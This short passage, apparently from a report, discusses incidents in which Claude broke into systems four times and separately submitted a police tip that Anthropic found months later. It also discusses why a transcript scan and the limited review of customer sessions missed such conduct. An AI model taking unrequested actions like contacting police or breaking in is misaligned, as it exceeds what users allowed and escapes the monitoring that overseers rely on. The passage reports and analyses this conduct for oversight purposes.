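Claude submitted the police tip on July 18, but Anthropic did not discover it until September 28. On September 9, Anthropic had reported that its scan of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents as severe as the four break-ins. The scan may not have included the session with the tip, or its results may have left out the tip as less serious than a break-in. Either way, the September 9 report did not establish that Claude had done nothing else wrong.

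Both reviews also dealt mainly with Anthropic's own tests, training and internal work. Searching customers' sessions on the same scale would mean reading, at least by machine, the mailboxes and documents of people who never agreed to it. Companies have good reason to be cautious about that, but such a search might reveal conduct that tests don't produce, since users give agents access to real accounts and ask for things no tester thought of.
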